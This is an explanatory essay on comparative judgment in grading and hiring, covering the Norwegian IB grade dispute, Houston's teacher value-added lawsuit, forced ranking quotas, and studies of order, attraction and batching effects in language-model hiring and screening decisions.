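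In August, Norway's data protection authority told the IB that it intended to order it to correct the grades of students in Norway. A privacy regulator could intervene because grades are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that also applies in Norway. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, describe three objections:

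- The grades were unfair because they did not rest on academic performance the students had demonstrated. A good student at a school with poor past results would get a lower grade, and schools new to the IB had less history behind them.
- The IB had not explained the method clearly enough, given how much the grades mattered to students.
- The grades were inaccurate, because the school context might not reflect a student's own ability or how she would have done in the exam.

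The University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR* quotes Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international work, as saying that the IB had in effect confined students to a segment based on their school's history, "even though all students are different".

The objection to inaccuracy seems too broad if it rules out every use of past students' results. If a school's teachers had predicted grades one level too high every year, the IB would have reason to discount their latest predictions. That record is evidence about the teachers, but much weaker evidence that a particular student's work is poor. If the school factor only corrected for over-prediction, it was easier to defend than Ofqual's method, because one student's good grade would not have left fewer good grades for classmates. The IB's secrecy made it hard to tell whether this was all the factor did, which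 strengthens the objection about transparency.

The authority gave the IB until 21 August to reply. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, reports that by 17 August the IB had adjusted its results and promised that no student would get a lower grade than before. Students gained something from the dispute, but the authority had issued only a draft order, which shows how one regulator interpreted the GDPR and does not establish that European law forbids grading with school data.

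### Teachers' scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with a "value-added" score from the software company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardized tests with average progress across Texas. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate might be off by chance. A result of 2 or more put a teacher "well above" average, and one below −2 "well below". A teacher's rating could therefore fall if pupils elsewhere in Texas learned more, even when her own pupils learned as much as the year before.

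For most of the period, pupils' progress counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but it never removed more than about a quarter of them in a year. In 2014, nine teachers and their union sued.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), was most troubled by how hard it was to correct a wrong score. The district had told teachers that to recalculate one teacher's score, it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' reports. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher facing dismissal could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others, and SAS kept its method secret even from the district.

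The table of first-aid marks shows why such a problem arises. If E's true mark is 40 but someone typed 60, correcting it moves C's z-score from +0.13 to +0.33, although C's own mark was correct. C could check all five marks, but a teacher in Houston would have needed the test results of pupils she had never taught to check her score. Small errors could matter because scores of −1.99 and −2.01 fell into different categories, although the teachers' expert noted that they do not differ meaningfully.

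The court did not object to comparison as such. It dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results. It also dismissed the claims of vagueness and unequal treatment. Only the procedural claim survived, so a score that depended on other teachers' results might have been lawful if teachers could check it.

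The district settled in October 2017, before the case reached trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. Education Week (2017) also reported the settlement.

### Quotas for good and bad employees

Some companies put a quota on each rating, a practice called "forced distribution". In the best-known version, General Electric under Jack Welch sorted its managers every year into a top 20 percent, a middle 70 percent and a bottom 10 percent. The quotas are meant to stop lenient bosses from rating everyone excellent. Ofqual had the same concern about teachers.

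A quota that is accurate for a whole company can be wrong for most of its small teams. Suppose that 10 percent of a company's staff perform badly, and that the company assigns people at random to teams of ten and requires each manager to name one bad performer. About 35 percent of teams will have no bad performer, but their managers must still name one. About 26 percent will have two or more, but their managers can name only one. The quota will therefore be wrong for about 61 percent of teams, even if every manager ranks the team perfectly. Ofqual needed an exception for small classes for the same reason.

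### A pass mark at the median

Language models can bring the same dependence into hiring even when they judge each applicant alone. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested nine general language models and a specialized model sold by their employer, the hiring software company Eightfold. Each model scored about 10,000 pairs of a real applicant and a job, one at a time. The researchers then used each model's median score as its pass mark.

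In the first-aid group, the median is 74 and C just passes. When F replaces E, the median rises to 78 and C fails. The decision therefore still depends on the pool if the employer puts every applicant in a separate prompt but then calculates the pass mark from the pool.

The median is a useful cut-off for an audit because the score that amounts to a pass varies between models. A shared cut-off would partly measure how generous each model is, whereas using the median makes the models more comparable, though not fully. Without ties, half the applicants would pass, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, passed about 68 percent, probably because many applicants shared the middle score.

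Anzenberg and colleagues then divided the pass rate of the lowest-scoring racial group by that of the highest. The ratio was 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Eightfold's own model. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The rules New York City adopted in 2023 for audits of hiring software also require auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median.

A ratio of pass rates measured at the median may not hold at the pass mark an employer uses. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. If the pass mark is the overall median, 54 percent of the higher-scoring group and 46 percent of the other pass, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only about the top 5 percent, the pass rates are about 6.1 and 4.0 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.66. The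 scores would then meet the 80 percent threshold in the audit but not when the employer uses them. An audit should therefore test the cut-off the employer plans to apply, and an employer should not adopt the median as its pass mark merely because auditors use it.

### Correcting the test or misjudging the person

Grading on a curve means setting grades by position in the group. Its defenders say that it corrects errors in the standard. If the average falls by eight points, they think it more likely that the exam was harder than that a whole year of students suddenly got worse. Critics reply that a curve denies some people a grade even though they reached the level for it. Both can be right, because a hard exam and a weak group both lower the average, and a curve adjusts the grades as if the exam were hard in either case.

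Which explanation is more likely depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose that marks have a standard deviation of 10 and that each class is a random sample of all students. The averages of classes of 25 will vary by about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25) just because of who is in them. A fall of 2 points could easily be chance, but a fall of 8 would be very unusual, so the exam was probably harder and a curve would help. Averages vary by about 5 points in classes of four and by only 0.1 in groups of 10,000. Real classes are not random samples, so a curve for a single school or one week's applicants is riskier than these figures suggest.

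England's ordinary exams use information about the group more carefully. In a normal year, exam boards predict national results from students' earlier attainment, use the prediction to suggest grade boundaries, and have senior examiners look at scripts before recommending the final ones. Some exams for 16-year-olds come in an easier and a harder version, and the boards include some of the same questions in both to compare their difficulty. Data about the group helps to set the boundary, but a student gets above it through what she wrote, whatever her classmates write, since one class hardly affects a national boundary. In 2020 there were no scripts, so data about the group had to be used both to set the boundaries and to decide which students got above them.

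This also limits the critics' complaint about 2020. The exam never took place, so nobody had reached an A in it, and the teachers' grades were predictions too. The students' better complaint was that Ofqual had fixed the number of As for their school before considering how good any of them was. C would have a simpler complaint about the first-aid course, because she took the exam. If her 74 shows that she can give CPR, F's arrival is no reason to withhold her certificate. A curve could do more harm in a weak class, where it would certify the best students even if none of them could give CPR.

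## What changes when candidates are listed in a different order

Researchers look for order effects by showing a model the same people in different orders. If a result depends on whose file came first, an institution can't defend it the way it can defend grading on a curve, by arguing that exams vary in difficulty.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

If a model's choice between two candidates changes with their order, it is hard to say which choice was the mistake, because in most hiring decisions nobody knows for certain who is better. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by building known differences into their résumés. For each of the 14 jobs, they began with a résumé that had only the required qualifications. They made 14 variants by removing one, two or three of these, or by adding one, two or three qualifications that were preferred but not required. For a software engineering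 job, they might remove the applicant's database experience or add experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software. To check the intended ranking, they asked people from the relevant fields to compare original and edited résumés, and 79.6 percent of 186 judgments agreed with it.

The researchers gave the four models pairs of résumés in both orders and allowed them to declare a tie. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, with Nemotron-3-Ultra choosing it "58% more" and DeepSeek-V4-Pro "45% more". It is unclear from the paper's wording whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If a model chose the stronger résumé 40 percent of the time when it came first, "58% more" would mean 63 percent as a relative increase and 98 percent in percentage points.

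When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win. That doesn't quite follow, because some of the other answers may have been ties. For example, a model could have chosen the stronger résumé 45 percent of the time, the weaker one 35 percent of the time, and a tie the other 20 percent.

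The researchers also gave the models groups of four applicants in all 24 possible orders, so that each applicant appeared in each place six times. The strongest applicant was the most likely choice overall, but that applicant's chances were highest at the end of the list and fell with each step towards the top. An employer that sorted applicants by an earlier test score, highest first, would therefore put its strongest applicant where the models were least likely to choose them.

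### Which end of the list helps

Other experiments have found an advantage at the top of the list. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that the better position depended on how good the applicants were. They sorted résumés for four professions into four levels of quality and tested three models from 2024 on them. They compared résumés from the same level and picked pairs in which neither résumé always won. The table shows how often each model chose the first résumé at temperature 1, a setting that makes its answers vary.

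| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first of two excellent applicants and the second of two weak ones, though they switched at different quality levels. With three applicants, GPT-4o-mini chose the one listed in the middle more than 80 percent of the time at every level except the best. In a simpler test, where models chose paint colours for a child's room, the larger and newer Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same shift. It chose the first colour 91 percent of the time when both were ideal and 2 percent of the time when both were harsh.

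Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training and exaggerate how far the option is above or below that standard. They add that it is unclear how this would make a model prefer the middle option of three.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested 22 models on 70 occupations. Each model read a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and chose the more suitable candidate. Across 30,690 decisions, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5 percent of the time. Twenty-one models favoured the first candidate and one favoured the second. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, so order had a larger effect than sex in this experiment.

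If Rozado had shown every pair in both orders, a 63.5 percent share of wins for the first-listed candidate would mean that changing the order changed the winner in at least 27 percent of pairs. A pair in which the same person always wins produces one win for first place and one for second, or 50 percent. Only pairs won by whoever comes first can raise the share above that. If 27 percent of pairs are of this type, with a share of 100 percent, and the other 73 percent have a share of 50 percent, the average is 63.5 percent.

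The effect of order also seems to depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models chose which of two people would get something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, or something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. The first-listed person got the good outcome 57.2 percent of the time, but order had little or no effect on who got the bad one. So the models were not simply naming the first person in the prompt, since that would also have given the first person the bad outcome more often.

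The models in Rozado's study favoured the candidate listed first, while those in Roy and colleagues' study favoured the one listed last. The pattern that Yin and colleagues found might explain part of this difference, because Rozado's CVs were all professional and polished, while many of the résumés in Roy and colleagues' study did not meet a requirement. It cannot explain all of it, because Roy and colleagues also found an advantage for the candidate listed last when the applicants differed only in extra qualifications.

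The effect of order probably also differs between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries of texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in one. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 68 and 38. An employer therefore can't assume that AI favours the first candidate. It has to test its own model with its own prompt, and test again when the model changes.

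### Breaking a tie and distorting a preference

An order effect might be harmless if the order is random and only decides between equally good applicants. Yin and colleagues call this tie-breaking, as opposed to distortion, in which the order overrides a preference the model would otherwise show.

Suppose a model values applicant X at 5 and applicant Y at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. When X is first, X wins by 5.2 to 5.1. When Y is first, Y wins by 5.3 to 5. At temperature zero the model always chooses the first applicant, exactly as it would if it valued them equally, so its choices don't reveal its preference for Y.

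Randomness can reveal the preference. Suppose that at a higher temperature the model adds a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first applicant's value, with every amount in that range equally likely.

- When X is first, X wins if the random amount is above −0.1. That covers 0.5 of the 0.8 range, so X wins 62.5 percent of the time.
- When Y is first, Y wins if the amount is above −0.3. That covers 0.7 of the range, so Y wins 87.5 percent of the time.

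If the employer uses both orders equally often, Y wins 62.5 percent of comparisons (the average of 37.5 and 87.5). If the model had valued both applicants at 5, the one listed first would have won 75 percent of the time, and each would have won half overall. So with enough repetitions, a researcher can tell a hidden preference from a real tie.

Yin and colleagues tried this on 12 combinations of model and quality level, with 600 comparisons for each. In five combinations, the model favored one of the résumés by a statistically significant margin. In the clearest case, Llama 3 8B chose one of two mediocre résumés 66 percent of the time.

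The other seven results do not show that the models were indifferent. If a model always chooses the second applicant, each applicant wins half the comparisons, whichever one the model would prefer without the order effect. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second résumé at least 99 percent of the time when both were mediocre or weak, so its even split between those résumés is very weak evidence of indifference.

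The résumé that Llama favoured may also not have been the better one. The pairs that Roy and colleagues built are more worrying because one résumé was better by design. The order affected how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger applicant, even though both models could respond to missing qualifications. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 percent of the missing requirements when the researchers asked about each qualification separately, and Nemotron-3-Ultra gave lower average scores in all 14 jobs after the researchers removed three requirements. This makes it less likely that the models were only breaking ties between résumés they couldn't tell apart.

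The best evidence of distortion comes from outside hiring. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and made copies with one added flaw. They then asked models which of the two designs was sounder, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66 percent of the time, but it was right in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs. It was therefore right in one order and wrong in the other for about 46 percent of pairs.

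Lucky guesses could have produced some of this, so the researchers had another model read the explanations that Opus 4.6 gave when it was right in only one order. According to that model, 92 percent of them correctly identified the added flaw. Opus 4.6 could therefore find the flaw in most of these pairs, but it still chose the flawed design when the order changed. The researchers left out pairs that several models found easy, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary comparisons.

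### Why exam questions give a different picture

By contrast, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models have less position bias than small ones, and that models which reason at length before answering are "nearly immune" to it. The researchers took about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, and measured how much accuracy changed. The accuracy of the very small Qwen3-1.7B varied by as much as 56.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 8.1 points when it answered directly and 1.5 points when prompted to think step by step.

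Roy and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both teams set the temperature to zero, so neither model size nor temperature can explain why order mattered so much more for résumés. Three other differences between the studies might explain it.

The effect of order depends on the task. If an exam question has one right answer and a model can identify it, the answer's position should matter little. Position may matter more with two applicants, who can both be suitable but have different strengths. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. The example of X and Y shows why, since a positional advantage of 0.2 can reverse a choice between 5 and 5.1, but not one between 5 and 6.

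Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested models on questions whose possible answers form a scale, and shuffled the answers twice. Depending on the model, only 58 to 78 percent of these questions got the same answer both times, but average accuracy changed by less than one point because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. An applicant who loses a job because of such a change is still harmed, even if a mistake in someone else's favour keeps the average the same.

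In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models chose between two people who had tried to persuade someone. Twelve of the models chose the person listed first between 45 and 58 percent of the time, so they had no strong overall preference for either position. The order could still have changed individual choices if changes in opposite directions roughly cancelled out.

Roy and colleagues do not say whether their models reasoned before choosing. If they didn't, reasoning might have reduced the effect considerably. However, Li and colleagues tested extended reasoning on only two models, both from DeepSeek. All four early reasoning models among Rozado's 22 still had a positional preference when they compared CVs, with three favouring the first candidate and one the second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that asking four small models to explain their reasoning made their position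 bias stronger, and in one case reversed it.

The strongest recent models do better. Ebadian and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9 percent of pairs, compared with 43 percent for Opus 4.6. But even Opus 5 was right in only one order for between a sixth and a fifth of pairs. Reasoning and better models seem to reduce order effects but not eliminate them when the choice is close. Giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same pairs of résumés with reasoning on and then off would directly test the effect of reasoning.

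The effect of order can also depend on the language. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to think step by step, its accuracy varied with the position of the answer by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. An employer that tests its system on English résumés can't assume the result holds for applications in other languages.

Special training may also make models less sensitive to candidate order. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) compared models trained to find the matching résumé in a list of candidates. A model with ordinary training remained very sensitive to where that résumé appeared, while a version designed to resist position bias gave stable results.

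### Order in human judgment

The order of candidates affects human interviewers too. Psychologists have studied decisions in job interviews since at least the 1950s. Yin and colleagues cite research showing that people can give extra weight to what they see first or last. People can also judge an applicant by contrast with the previous one, so that an average applicant seems better after a weak one. By 1973 psychologists were trying to train interviewers to avoid such contrast effects. Yin and colleagues say they know of no human counterpart to the models' switch from favoring the first applicant to favoring the second as applicants get worse, or to their preference for the middle applicant of three.

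Direct comparisons between people and models have mixed results. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing from a list of 48 songs had a stronger position bias than AI agents did. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a stronger order effect in models, using scenarios about a man and a woman in the same profession. Which of the two came first had a large effect on the judgments of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but no significant effect on people's judgments.

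Neither experiment involved job interviews, so they don't show whether a model or an interviewer would treat applicants more fairly. But order effects are much easier to detect in a model, because an employer can rerun the prompt in seconds with the files reversed, while an interviewer who has met A and then C can't meet them again for the first time in the opposite order. Because the check is so quick, an employer that never runs it is harder to excuse.

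### When order decides who is chosen

An applicant's place in a prompt is never a reason to choose or reject her, because it has no bearing on how well she would do the job. The order of a list can be informative, as when a recruiter puts the most promising applicants first or a council lists families by the date they applied for housing. But then the reason is the recruiter's opinion or the date, and the institution can state it openly and decide how much weight to give it. Position bias is a very poor substitute for that decision. With the models that Roy and colleagues tested, being listed first would have hurt the applicants the recruiter thought most promising.

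An order effect does not always change who gets a place. Take the five applicants who scored 82, 78, 74, 71 and 60, and suppose the model adds five points to whoever is listed last. If there are two places, A and B normally get them.

| Last in the list | Score with the extra five points | Who gets the two places |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87 | A and B |
| B | 83 | A and B |
| C | 79 | A and C |
| D | 76 | A and B |
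| E | 65 | A and B |

Only C can gain a place by being listed last, and only B can lose a place as a result. This would happen one time in five if the order were random, but every time if C were always listed last.

The number of places determines whose result depends on the order. If there were only one place, A would lose it to B, by 83 to 82, whenever B was listed last. With a pass mark of 70 and no limit on places, the order would not change any of these applicants' results, because E would still fail with 65 when listed last. But an applicant who would otherwise score 66 would pass only if listed last.

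The order in which candidates are listed changes who is chosen when the advantage of a good position is larger than the gap in scores between the candidates just above and just below the cut-off. This is most likely when many applicants have similar scores. In *You're Hired*, where scores bunched at 9 and 9.5, an advantage of slightly more than half a point could put any of those candidates first.

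## What changes when different candidates are judged together

Shuffling the files gives every applicant the same chance of a favourable place in the list, but it doesn't change who the other applicants are. A model might still show a cohort effect, for example by preferring A to B when only those two are in the prompt, but B to A when D's résumé is there too. Psychologists and economists have looked for such effects in human choices since about 1960, mostly using two tests.

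### What a newcomer may change

The stricter test is independence of irrelevant alternatives: the relative preference between two options should stay the same when someone adds or removes a third. A model's choices often vary from run to run, so researchers usually apply the test to the odds. The psychologist Duncan Luce gave each option a fixed strength and made its chance of being chosen equal to its share of the total:

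chance of A = strength of A ÷ sum of the strengths of everyone in the set

Suppose A has a strength of 4, and B and D have 2 each. Without D, A wins 67 percent of the time and B wins 33 percent. With D, A wins 50 percent and B wins 25 percent. Both lose some of their chance to D, but A is still twice as likely to win as B.

A sensible chooser can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) retells an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music. For a hiring equivalent, suppose an employer is equally likely to pick A or B, but the database still holds an old copy of A's CV. Luce's formula gives each of the three files a one-third chance, so a clerical error lowers B's chance from a half to a third. A more reasonable choice rule would keep B's chance at a half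 and give each copy of A's CV a quarter. This changes the odds between A's current CV and B from 1:1 to 1:2, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but is fairer to B.

Regularity is the weaker requirement that adding an option must not raise any other option's chance of being chosen. The reasonable treatment of the duplicate satisfies regularity, since it lowers the chance of A's current CV and doesn't change B's. Violating regularity is harder to defend, because adding a candidate who doesn't get the job then makes someone else more likely to get it.

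### A weaker candidate who helps a stronger one

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested regularity on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one prompt, the model has to act as a fair recruiter and hire one nurse. The prompt lists each candidate's years of experience in two equally important skills. It identifies the candidates by letters, which are replaced here with the names Kim, Lee and Max.

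| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 3 years | 6 years |
| Lee | 6 years | 3 years |
| Max | 2 years | 5 years |

Kim's lead over Lee in patient care is as large as Lee's lead over Kim in the other skill, so a model that weighs the skills equally should be indifferent between them. Max has less experience than Kim in both skills but more than Lee in patient care. An employer who can hire Kim has no reason to hire Max, so Max's application should not affect the choice between Kim and Lee. In the attraction effect, adding Max makes the chooser pick Kim more often. If the model chose Kim in 50 of 100 runs without Max and 60 of 100 with Max, the result would violate regularity.

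Consumer researchers documented the effect in 1982, and Scott Highhouse found it in people's hiring decisions in 1996. Other researchers have reported it in monkeys, frogs and an amoeboid organism, so it doesn't seem to depend on reasoning about jobs. Some attempts to reproduce it in people have failed.

Valkanova and Yordanov ran the test for six jobs, from welder to social psychologist. They averaged over all the orders of the candidates, so a preference for one place in the list could not produce the result. For GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities directly, and for GPT-4 they collected 600 answers for each set of candidates. Adding the weaker candidate raised the stronger one's chances in every job with both models, except when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer. One of the qualifications for that job was a degree, and the effect appeared once the weaker candidate had the same degree as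 the stronger one. The average effect was larger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

The researchers also tried other kinds of newcomer. One who was worse than both Kim and Lee made little difference, but GPT-4 tended to favour whoever was in the middle. For instance, Kim's chances rose when the newcomer had 1 and 8 years, which made Kim's 3 and 6 look like a compromise.

Irrelevant facts about the added candidate also mattered. With GPT-3.5, the weaker candidate helped the stronger one only if the prompt used the same pronoun for both. In two of the jobs, adding a weaker man lowered a woman's chances even though she had more of both qualifications than he did. A long warning that explained the attraction effect and told the model to ignore such candidates did not reliably help. With GPT-4, it weakened or reversed the effect in some jobs and slightly strengthened it in others.

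Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by sending a real CV and a slightly worse fake one. An employer could also create the problem by accident if its database still holds an applicant's older, thinner CV. But the experiment was much simpler than real hiring. Each candidate was described by little more than two numbers, and the model had to answer with a single letter. A model that reasoned before answering might disregard Max for being worse than Kim in both skills.

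### Later tests of the same requirement

No published study seems to have repeated the nurse experiment on the leading models of 2026, but tests of other choices suggest that the problem persisted after GPT-4. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found both the attraction effect and the preference for compromises in several GPT models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch in which inferior products changed what AI shopping agents chose.

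Removing an option that a model almost never picks can change the odds between the other options. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. With all the answers available, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84 percent and "not very important" 7 percent. If the researcher removes "not at all important", which had a very low probability, those figures might become 75 and 15 percent, and the odds between the two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

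*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. The researchers made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each option on a list. Most of the texts were requests to a bank or a digital assistant, and the options were things the customer might want. The researchers measured the odds between the correct option and its strongest rival, then added a third option. Adding a news topic, which got at most 0.1 percent of the probability, typically multiplied or divided those odds by 1.2 or slightly more, even after the researchers allowed for variation between identical calls. With 255 options on the list, the factor was between 2 and 3. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model, before and after further training, and the odds changed in both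 versions.

Rajput and colleagues, however, did not find an attraction effect. An option that resembled the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and so helped the correct one. Bakshi and colleagues found something similar when language models picked the best of three answers written by other models. Adding a near-copy of one of those other models mostly took votes from the model it resembled, although the pattern was weaker within individual questions. Max may have helped Kim because he was plainly inferior to her, whereas these added options were close substitutes for the ones they hurt. An applicant therefore can't assume that a similar rival will hurt her chances or that a weaker one won't affect them.

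### Separate verdicts in one prompt

If only one person can get the job, a newcomer's chance has to come from somebody. Batching is different, because the model gives each item its own verdict and every item could pass. Xie and Alanwar write separability, the property that batching relies on, as an equation:

Y(i, c) = Y(i, c′)

Here Y is the verdict on item i, and c and c′ are two contexts in which the item might appear. A context consists of the item's place in the prompt, the other items, and their order. The two verdicts must match for every item and every pair of contexts. A score can change between contexts without changing the decision. If C scores 78 in one batch and 74 in another, her score is not separable, but with a pass mark of 70 she passes in both.

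C's neighbours can affect her result in two ways: through what they wrote, and through the verdicts the model has already given them.

Xie and Alanwar gave models three tasks, each with 2,000 items. The models rated the harm in social media comments, graded students' short answers to science questions against a reference answer, and guessed the star rating of a customer's review. Xie and Alanwar turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was correct. The models judged each item both alone and in random batches of 25. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did all three tasks. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters did only the comments and the science answers.

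| Task and models | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Excess over the largest effect of a trivial change |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and student answers, five smaller models | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Comments and student answers, four larger models | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
| Reviews, five smaller models | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

The trivial changes were relabeling the items, rewording the instruction, and running the same prompts one at a time. Models are sensitive to almost any change in a prompt, so only the part of an effect that exceeds what these changes produce is evidence about the batch.

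The reviews were easy to rate because a customer's text usually makes the rating obvious. The model's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether a decision would stay the same. Even when a model was sure about a comment or a student answer on its own, its decision differed between two batches 6 to 21 percent of the time. With only five items in a prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions already differed from those the model made on single items.

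Xie and Alanwar tested how the neighbours affected a verdict by stopping the model just before it wrote one, replacing part of what came before it, and reading the new probabilities. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions on comments and student answers. Replacing the neighbours' texts but keeping their verdicts changed 9 to 26 percent. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level, where possible, changed 8 to 54 percent. If the same happens with applicants' files, C could fail partly because the model misjudged someone listed before her.

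### Place, order and membership

A new random batch changes several things at once, so Xie and Alanwar also changed each one separately. The table shows the results on the student answers for Qwen3-4B, the model in the earlier biology example.

| What the researchers changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The labels on the answers | 1.6% |
| The wording of the instruction | 4.7% |
| The order of the neighbours, with the answer in the same place | 8.0% |
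| The order of the whole batch, including the answer's place | 12.0% |
| The neighbours and their order, with the answer in the same place | 12.2% |
| Everything about the batch | 13.5% |

Reordering the whole batch changed 12.0 percent of decisions, and drawing a new batch changed 13.5 percent. New neighbours therefore add 1.5 points, or about 11 percent of the total effect. By the same method, the answer's own place adds 1.3 points. Most of the rest comes from the order of the neighbours. The 8.0 percent figure for neighbour order is slightly too low, because the researchers measured it at five fixed places that included the first, where the model has no earlier verdicts to influence it.

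The other models showed a similar pattern. Xie and Alanwar also estimated how much each part contributed to variation in the scores behind the decisions. In their most precise experiment, which put every batch in nine different orders, batch membership accounted for 11 to 22 percent of the variation between batches.

So a cohort effect exists, but it is the smaller part of what batching does. The largest part comes from the order of the other candidates. This isn't quite an order effect in the usual sense, because the candidate's own position doesn't change. C could be judged with the same 24 people, and with her file still twelfth, but fail because A and B had swapped places. No view about fair competition could justify that, since she faces the same rivals in both cases.

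### Why accuracy hardly changes

An employer that checked a batched system against human judgments would probably miss all this. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with the AUROC, a common metric that gives the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one (counting ties as half). For the five smaller models, batching changed the AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010 on the comments and student answers.

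As with the shuffled answer options, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model misjudges 25 percent of students' answers in one set of batches and 25 percent when the same answers are batched differently, with 18 percent misjudged both times. Then 7 percent are wrong only the first time and 7 percent only the second, so the decision changes for 14 percent of students while overall accuracy stays the same.

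The number who pass can change too. Qwen3-4B marked 43 percent of the student answers correct when it graded them one at a time and 34 percent in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. The AUROC measures only how well a grader ranks the answers, so it doesn't change when the grader becomes uniformly stricter, even if more students fail.

Small changes in scores can also change a surprising number of decisions. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the pass mark is the median. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, or 100, so if the batch accounts for 1 percent of it, the batch's effect has a standard deviation of 1 point. Near the middle of the curve, each one-point interval contains about 4 percent of applicants. The effects of two random batches on the same applicant differ by about 1.1 points on average. The pass mark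 therefore falls between the two scores of about 4.5 percent of applicants, who pass in one batch and fail in the other.

Xie and Alanwar derive the exact share for a pass mark at the median. If D is the batch's share of the variance, it is

share of decisions that change = arccos(1 − D) ÷ π

With D at 10 percent, 14.4 percent of decisions change. Ten times the variance produces only about three times as many changes, because the number of people close enough to the pass mark to be affected depends on the size of the effect in points, which grows with the square root of the variance. An employer that cut the variance to a hundredth would still have a tenth as many changed decisions. The AUROC falls roughly in proportion to the variance, so a small batch effect barely lowers it.

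When the pass mark is high, the share of all applicants whose result changes between batches understates the effect on those who pass. If only the top 5 percent pass and the batch accounts for 1 percent of the variance, the same model of scores implies that about 1.2 percent of all applicants would get a different result in a second batch. Half of them passed the first time, so about 12 percent of successful applicants would fail in a second batch.

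### Screening research papers in batches

Researchers writing a literature review often have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to include. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, gave this task to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini, which are larger than most of the models Xie and Alanwar tested. The models screened papers for five software engineering reviews, for which people had already made the decisions, both one at a time and in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6 to 26.7 percent of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3 to 14.0 percent of GPT-5-mini's.

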